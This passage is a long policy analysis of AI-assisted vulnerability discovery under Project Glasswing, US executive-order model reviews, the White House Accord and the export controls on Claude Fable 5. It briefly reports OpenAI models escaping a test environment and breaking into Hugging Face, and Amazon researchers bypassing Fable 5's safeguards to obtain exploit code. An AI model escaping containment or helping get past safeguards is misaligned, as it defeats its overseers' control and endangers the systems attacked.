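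Disclosures of high-impact flaws also rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm each month. "High-impact" is a broad category that covers every flaw whose potential damage is above the median for all published flaws, and about half of the partners' earlier disclosures already qualified. More tellingly, disclosures of flaws that require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as disclosures of memory errors like the one in libpane, which a crash can confirm automatically.

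Mosk also checked whether the partners were merely disclosing a backlog of old flaws. Before access, the median time between reserving a CVE number and disclosing the flaw in a partner's product was 75 days. Afterwards it was 22 days, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change. These results make a backlog unlikely, but they don't prove that the partners fixed flaws faster, because a company that finds its own flaw may reserve the number only once the fix is ready.

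### Whether repair kept up

Mosk found no slowdown in fixing flaws. His best evidence comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and records when it reports each one to the vendor. Relative to other vendors, the partners took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass many of the fixes on to users, had no access to the model, and their median time to ship a fix stayed at one day.

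Both measures mainly track flaws that somebody fixed and published, so they cannot show a backlog of undisclosed ones. The main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms, but The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the programme by October. Many of those may be in private systems and never need a CVE entry, but Mosk accepts that a shortage of people to write fixes could be delaying disclosure of the rest.

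In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, gives a bleaker count based on Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws. In early September, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 had been fixed. Two months later, 217 had been fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

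The two findings are compatible because Garrity and Mosk were probably counting different flaws. Garrity's total is close to the 23,019 suspected flaws from Anthropic's open-source scan in May, which Anthropic must report to outside maintainers. Mosk studied the products of large companies, which fix flaws faster because they repair their own code.

### What happened to outside researchers

Outside researchers who earn bug bounties could not use Mythos Preview, but from April some of them were competing with security teams that could. Mosk followed 7,237 bounty researchers, all credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and measured how much of each person's work that year was on the partners' code.

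After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than those with no such history, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Researchers were just as likely to be active in a given month as before. Mosk concludes that they moved to software the model had not reached, so firms outside the programme would also get part of the benefit of restricted release.

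The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 7% to 80% fewer flaws. The absolute decline is tiny, at about one flaw fewer every two years for researchers who had mostly studied the partners' code. Some of the decline also seems to have begun in 2025, as people whom Mosk had selected for being active in 2024 returned to their usual level of activity.

Outside reports to the average partner roughly tripled, from 18 to 54 a month, mostly because of people who had not been credited in 2024. Established specialists lost ground while newcomers reported more, and it is hard to see how Mythos Preview alone could have caused both.

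Mosk did not measure how researchers' pay changed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes a change in Google's bounty rewards and bonuses. It predicts that companies will pay less for a suspected flaw and more for a report that saves them work, such as one that includes a tested fix. If that happens, a researcher could stay in the market but earn less.

### Why a falling share of attacks is weak evidence of protection

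Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. This is the paper's most attractive result. The table lists it with the related estimates and approximate 95% ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome for the partners' flaws | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to large non-Chinese firms |
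| --- | --- | --- |
| Share exploited within one month | −0.92 points (−1.77 to −0.07) | −0.61 points (−1.67 to +0.45) |
| Share exploited within three months | −0.78 points (−1.82 to +0.25) | −1.24 points (−2.23 to −0.25) |
| Share already exploited at publication | −0.85 points (−1.56 to −0.14) | −0.87 points (−1.64 to −0.11) |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few cases to rely on | −34% (−68% to +38%) |

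The shares all fall, but each comparison gives a clear result for only one of the first two time windows. With so few treated firms, the true uncertainty ranges are probably even wider, and Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The comparison with Chinese firms rests on especially little evidence, because attackers exploited only eight of those firms' flaws within three months, and the first evidence of attacks on Chinese products typically appears about six months after publication.

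The larger problem is the last row. Suppose a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two of them. The next month it searches its code with a better tool and publishes 200, and attackers again use two. The share has fallen from 2% to 1%, but its customers have suffered just as many attacks. Something like this, which Mosk calls "dilution", happened to the partners. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the partners' flaws a month both before and after the launch, while total disclosures rose by two thirds or more.

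He looked for stronger evidence in zero-days, because attackers should have fewer secret flaws left to use if the partners were finding them first. The number of zero-days did not change. Their share of the partners' disclosures fell by 60% to 70%, but the number is the better test. The share would fall anyway, because scanning code adds flaws that were rarely discovered by investigating an attack.

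Mosk replies that a decline would take time to appear. Attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's zero-days before the launch, and with only about four a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year. This is reasonable. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a theoretical model of when to release AI systems, gives some idea of how large an effect to expect. Under the settings chosen in the paper, giving defenders 168 days of exclusive access cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, about a fifth. A cut of that size would reduce the partners' zero-days over six months from about 24 to 19, a difference that could easily happen by chance. Nobody has yet observed the protection that the head start was meant to provide, but the lack of a decline doesn't prove that early access failed.

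The unchanged number of attacks helps to answer a different worry, that publishing so many flaws would give attackers more to exploit. The extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones according to EPSS, a public system that scores how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attacks may not have risen because attackers have limited time and pick only the most profitable flaws. If so, cheap AI labour could remove that limit.

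The data also end at the vendor's fix and do not show who installed it, so the libpane hospital would look the same in this study whether it updated on the first day or never. The estimates exclude flaws that attackers start exploiting after more than three months.

### Other explanations for the rise

Anthropic picked American companies with widely used software as partners, and such companies could have increased their security work in the spring of 2026 even without early access, for instance because Anthropic's announcement alarmed them. Mosk's method controls for permanent differences between firms, such as size, but not for a new increase in effort. He did test whether the partners' disclosures had diverged earlier. He found no effect from a pretend launch in April 2025, and no clear divergence in the months before the partners had access.

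Since 2021, Chinese law has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix exists. The law does not bias the comparison if it stayed the same throughout, but tightening it in April 2026 would have had the same effect as the regulator in the invented example. Mosk found no sign of such a change. Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month through their own channels after the launch, up from 46, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. He cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

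A drop in CVE numbers from VulDB also distorts his figures. VulDB, a private database that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued 172 of them in April but only 85 in May, 34 in June and 18 in July. The drop must have made the partners' growth look larger in early summer, though VulDB's numbers recovered in August.

The most serious difficulty is that the comparison may capture the benefit of American AI in general, because Chinese firms could not use American models at all. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and when Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the effect he attributed to Mythos Preview fell from 119% to about 63%. That adjustment probably goes too far, because it counts the change in March as the older model's effect, although partners were already using Mythos Preview by then. The adjustment makes little difference in the version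 that gives big publishers more weight.

Other evidence points to an early start. VulnCheck quotes the Firefox team as saying it had been using frontier models around the clock since February. Poleg, who tracks serious flaws at twenty large vendors, notes that the rise was under way that month. A model that most outsiders didn't have can't easily explain why outside reports to the partners tripled. Some of those reports may have come from one partner examining another's products, but reports from individuals with no stated employer tripled too.

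### The rise outside the partner firms

The research organisation Epoch AI counts high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major software and hardware organisations, including at least eight of Mosk's 13 firms. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) initially reported about 1,500 for June, more than 3.5 times the highest month before the launch. After revisions to the data, Epoch AI (2026) put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500, which is about five times the earlier record of roughly 490.

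These counts confirm that the surge Mosk reported is real, not an artefact of his statistics. Without a comparison group, though, they cannot separate the effect of Glasswing from that of OpenAI's similar programme or of a general enthusiasm for hunting flaws, which Epoch AI lists as a possible cause.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also covers every organisation that issues CVE numbers. Together, these organisations published 5,422 high or critical flaws in July 2026. The 21 large organisations accounted for fewer than half, and the rest published about 2,900, well above the 1,667 that all issuers had published in July 2025. By October the monthly total for flaws of every severity had reached 17,004, four times the figure of a year earlier. Mythos Preview could have helped find flaws far outside its partners' products, since partners also scanned open-source code, but about 200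 partner organisations are unlikely to explain a rise on this scale.

No replication of Mosk's study appears to have come out yet. The closest to an independent check is *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the US standards institute NIST and two universities. They examined more than 300,000 CVE records and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. They found that disclosures overall had more than doubled in 2026 and, like Mosk, saw no noticeable change in the time from report to fix. They also saw no noticeable change in the time from publication to attack, which Mosk could not estimate because attackers had first exploited only five of the partners' newly published flaws within 90 days after publication.

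They disagree with him about how much a single restricted model mattered. They judge that AI agents could already find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help by October 2025, six months before Glasswing, and that within months open-weight models matched them at finding and confirming flaws. If that is right, much of the surge would have come without Mythos Preview, and the partners' advantage was having a better tool than everyone else for a few months.

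## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

If early access helps defenders for only a few months, a government that wants to test a model before its wider release has to do so quickly or while defenders are already using it. The US government had been arranging such tests since 2024 under voluntary agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept the tests voluntary but gave the NSA the central role and made the main test secret. Officials then wrote a framework for the reviews, but the White House decided not to publish it.

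### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, examine their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, which renegotiated both agreements to match the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails.

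By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that developers had not released. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, adds that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Tests of these versions measure the worst case, not how well the public version would resist misuse.

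Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. The government could therefore use classified knowledge in these tests before Trump signed the order. CAISI could not delay a release, however. If it found a problem, it could tell the developer, who would decide what to do. The announcement named none of the models CAISI had evaluated and gave no results.

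CAISI is also very small for this work. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

### The signing that Trump called off

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison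 Foerster, says the underlying worry was American competitiveness.

The most important change was a shorter review. The May draft had a 90-day review period, and the order Trump signed twelve days later allows at most 30, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. The industry objected to the longer period, probably because a developer that waits three months may see a rival release a comparable model first. Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests many times, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed only 15.4 hours to get through UK AISI's hardest network, but is probably too short to build a new test if the old ones are too easy.

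### What section 3 provides

Executive Order 14409 was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a test for models and a framework for sharing them.

| Subject | What section 3 provides | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | A classified benchmarking process assesses a model's advanced cyber capabilities | The tasks, the computing budget, and whether safeguards are on |
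| Threshold | The NSA director decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Pentagon | Whether a developer can dispute the decision |
| Access | Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners" | Who counts as a partner, and whether any partner may start sooner |
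| Choice of partners | Developers can work with the government to select them | The criteria, and who has the final word |
| Confidentiality | Access comes with rules on secrecy, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use | The rules themselves |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | Powers that the government holds under other laws |

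A developer can't determine on its own whether its model is covered, because it doesn't know the test. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* therefore advises companies whose models have significant cyber capabilities to expect that they will need to ask the government. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company that asks may still not learn how close its next model is to being covered.

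The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a minor role. The agencies had to consult it, through the director of NIST, when they designed the process, but it is not listed among those the NSA director consults about the threshold. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the strongest models and how much the public should see. CAISI still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. By August, according to the Associated Press, members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped.

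The licensing clause stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a compulsory licence, but it leaves their other powers, such as export controls, intact. Under a later clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If a review ran to 40 days, the developer could withdraw its cooperation, but it would need another legal basis, such as a contract, to sue.

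Section 3 also sets no consequences for a bad test result. Officials who find a model dangerous can warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the section gives them no power to require a delay. It also has no instructions for testers who find flaws in other people's software. The order leaves the repair of those flaws to a separate clearinghouse, now known as Gold Eagle.

A provision outside section 3 also affects who gets a model early. It requires CISA to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Project Glasswing tended to put such organisations last because it ranked organisations by how many people an attack could reach. The order therefore differs in aim, although it sets aside no new money for this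 help.

### The framework of August

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present.

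It is unclear how firmly anyone committed to the arrangement. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. But the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the framework's details. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that other defenders of the decision not to publish the framework cited national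 security and noted that the document was still evolving.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people whom officials briefed. They told Axios that the framework applies to models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. A mix of administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

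If these accounts are right, an open model could fall outside the framework's review even if its cyber capabilities pass the threshold, which is all the order requires for a model to be covered. "State-of-the-art" is also a relative standard. Mythos Preview would surely have met it in April, but a new closed model with the same abilities, and just as useful to a thief, might not meet it in December.

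Another reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. It is unclear whose employees this means. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a serious restriction because companies use unreleased models in their own work. It could equally refer to government staff, which would make it an ordinary security precaution.

Leaving out open models makes sense for Chinese ones, because a voluntary American programme has no power over Moonshot AI or Alibaba. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the programme was "never going to be the right tool" for their models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The US government has separately considered trade restrictions and an official warning against using these models.

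The exclusion is harder to justify for American developers such as Nvidia. A review of an open model can change what attackers get only if it happens before the model is published. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released", which would not prevent officials from testing them beforehand. According to the Daily Signal, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models, but there is no public sign that they have.

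The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no published version is known to have appeared since. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much developers have used it. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month, as Forlini notes. Both happened before the framework existed. A government test of a later model therefore doesn't prove that the developer used the framework, since it could have relied on its CAISI agreement or an informal arrangement.

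### The White House Accord and the new task force

In the autumn the administration relied more on companies' own checks. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft is not a signatory, though it has a testing agreement with CAISI and attended the August meeting.

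The Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use to prevent behavior such as breaking into systems without permission. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. A committee of independent board members reads the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

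The Accord mainly covers models that do things their developers never intended, whereas reviews under the order assess how much a model could help an attacker. Government staff do the testing under the order, while the company hires the auditor under the Accord. The Accord followed several incidents of unintended model behavior, including one in July in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A company could satisfy the Accord without ever showing a model to the government before release.

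Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. It could still acquire some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. On 3 December the signatories also agreed to dates for some of the work, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committees to first meet by the end of January. These dates make it possible to check whether a company has taken each step, but not how well.

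Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Its vice chair, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, said on 4 November that it would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI laboratories, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The list would help developers, but it would not reveal the NSA's threshold or the framework's terms.

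The administration has renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring it more influence and money. Its reports are no longer public, so outsiders would have difficulty telling who is right.

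### How much of the head start a review uses

Suppose that on 1 March a developer finishes a model that is better at cyber work than anything else available. If open-weight models still lag by the four to seven months that UK AISI estimated in July 2026, a comparable model will become available for anyone to download between 1 July and 1 October.

If the partners have to wait until the government has had the model for 30 days, they start on 31 March. They lose 30 days of their head start, which is about 25% of the 122 days in the faster case and about 14% of the 214 days in the slower case. If they start on 1 March, alongside the government's testers, they lose no days.

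| When partners get the model | Head start of four months (122 days) | Head start of seven months (214 days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During the review | None used, 122 days left | None used, 214 days left |
| After a 30-day review | 25% used, 92 days left | 14% used, 184 days left |
| After a 90-day review, as in the May draft | 74% used, 32 days left | 42% used, 124 days left |

If a partner found the libpane flaw on 1 March, the hospital would be safe 105 days later, on 14 June, 17 days before the earliest date for a comparable open model. If the partner had to wait for the review, the hospital would install the update on 14 July, 13 days too late. With a seven-month head start, the hospital would be in time either way.

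The order's wording suggests that partners get the model only after the government's review, because it counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) interprets the order as giving the model first to the government, then to selected partners and finally to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also puts the government's window before the release to partners. Several news reports instead count back from the public release, which would let partners use the model during the review. The framework may settle the question. Its reported limits on access suggest that partners wait, because a bank or a browser maker is unlikely to have the model if the developer's own employees can hardly use it during those weeks.

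The calculation assumes that the model is ready for partners on the day the review begins and that the government uses all 30 days, the maximum under the order. If the developer needs those weeks for its own final checks, the review adds less delay, or none. Some overlap is likely because the request is for nearly finished models.

A more doubtful assumption is that the open model arrives on the same date with or without a review. US officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. To the extent that these developers depend on distillation, keeping the American model private for another month also delays their models, so defenders lose less than 30 days of their head start. But defenders have a shorter head start against an attacker who steals the model or gets around its safeguards, so a month is a larger share of it.

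The calculation also leaves out any contribution government testers make to defence. If they spend the 30 days finding and reporting flaws in widely used software, not all of that time is lost. Even so, letting a few partners begin on the first day seems better. The government could no longer object before any outsider had the model, but it could still object before the much larger public release.

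### The case for the order

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The most practical benefit is early warning, since officials who use a model for a month before its public release learn what it can break into. A month is too little time to repair much, given that libpane's maintainers took 67 days to publish one fix, but it is enough to disconnect a weak system from the internet or monitor it more closely.

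The NSA also knows things a civilian tester may not, such as how foreign intelligence services attack and which flaws they use. It can test a model against that knowledge only if the test stays secret. Secrecy also prevents developers from training a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on the test's tasks.

However, a model that finds unknown flaws would also be valuable for the NSA's intelligence work. The order requires rules on how the government may use a model during the review, and the reported logs would help to enforce them. People outside the process can't read the rules or the logs, so they have to trust that the agency uses its month with the model for defence.

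Supporters can also point out that officials have no veto under section 3, so a slow or mistaken reviewer can't keep a useful product off the market. Companies may also be franker with testers who can't punish them for what they find. But a developer can ignore a serious warning. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objects in TechCentral.ie that the country still has no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of such models. Unlike a voluntary framework, a statute could give officials the power to delay releases and define the limits of that power.

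### The objections

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". The complaint came from both political parties. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are public records.

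Officials reply that the document touches on national security and will change as the technology does. National security justifies hiding the test questions, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know who decides, how long they have and whether a developer can appeal. The expected changes are an even weaker reason for secrecy, since agencies regularly publish rules and later amend them.

According to Nolan, smaller developers worry that customers will come to prefer models that look "government-approved", which in practice means closed models from a few large companies. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model at all. The reply is that a developer outside the framework avoids a month's delay and the cost of secure testing, which could help it catch up. That may reassure a company selling to consumers, but much less so one selling to hospitals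 or banks, whose buyers care about official approval. Publishing the criteria would help here too, because a small company could then show that its model had fallen below the threshold rather than been rejected.

Another objection is that the order requires too little evidence. It asks for access to a model but does not require developers to document the model's training, its safeguards or their own test results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* calls for developers to disclose any system that reaches the state of the art, whatever its stage of development. The Hugging Face break-in supports that view. It happened during testing, so a review of a nearly finished product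 would have come too late to prevent it.

In the order's defence, testers who can use a model directly may learn more than they would from a developer's documents. Requiring documents at every stage would also bring the process closer to the licensing that section 3 disclaims. But the value of direct access depends on the testers, and CAISI, which has the most experience of working openly with developers, has a tiny budget and no permanent director. The public has no way to judge the NSA's tests. The objection seems right about early disclosure, at least for models that a company already uses internally for cyber work.

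The hardest criticism to answer is that companies can't safely refuse a voluntary review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the voluntary framework as having "mandatory implications", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The government is a large customer, it helps to choose the trusted partners, and it alone knows the threshold. An official who disliked a company could use all three against it without issuing a formal refusal.

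The order itself rules out compulsory licensing, and no developer is known to have suffered for declining a review under it. That is a reasonable defence of the order, but the government has acted against Anthropic by other means. When Trump signed the order, the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's own restrictions. Later that month, the government took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market using export controls, which did not require section 3.

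## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that kept government reviews voluntary, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the department's order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

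### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, of which Mythos 5 had fewer. Fable 5's main protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like dangerous cyber work.

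Besides openly harmful requests, the classifiers block work that could help either attackers or defenders, such as searching a program for flaws, and some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A programmer with an innocent question may therefore be refused, but someone who gets just past the classifiers should get help only with harmless work.

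The US government had tested these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

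A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

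Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

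The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

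Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

These accounts can be reconciled. Anthropic may have been willing to repair a fault but not to withdraw a product before seeing the evidence, and an official in a hurry could have taken that for a refusal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

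### How an export rule stopped domestic use

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

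The last two words extended the order to foreign nationals inside the United States. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore applied to a Canadian programmer in Chicago as much as to one in Toronto, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. American citizens could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by shutting everyone out.

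Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

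Neither ground fits the case well. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet exchanges text with it and never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

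The government's best reply may be that access to a model makes distillation possible, meaning that someone could train a copy on the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, chatting with a model should not count as exporting it merely because someone might distill it.

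The procedure was also unusual. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could therefore impose the restriction alone, but a licence application from Anthropic would also have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the US House of Representatives from both parties had already asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency and public-notice steps that the statute sets for emerging technologies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide, but the department has not renounced its reading of the law.

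### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nobody disputes that the bypass existed, but people disagree about whether an attacker would have gained anything new from it.

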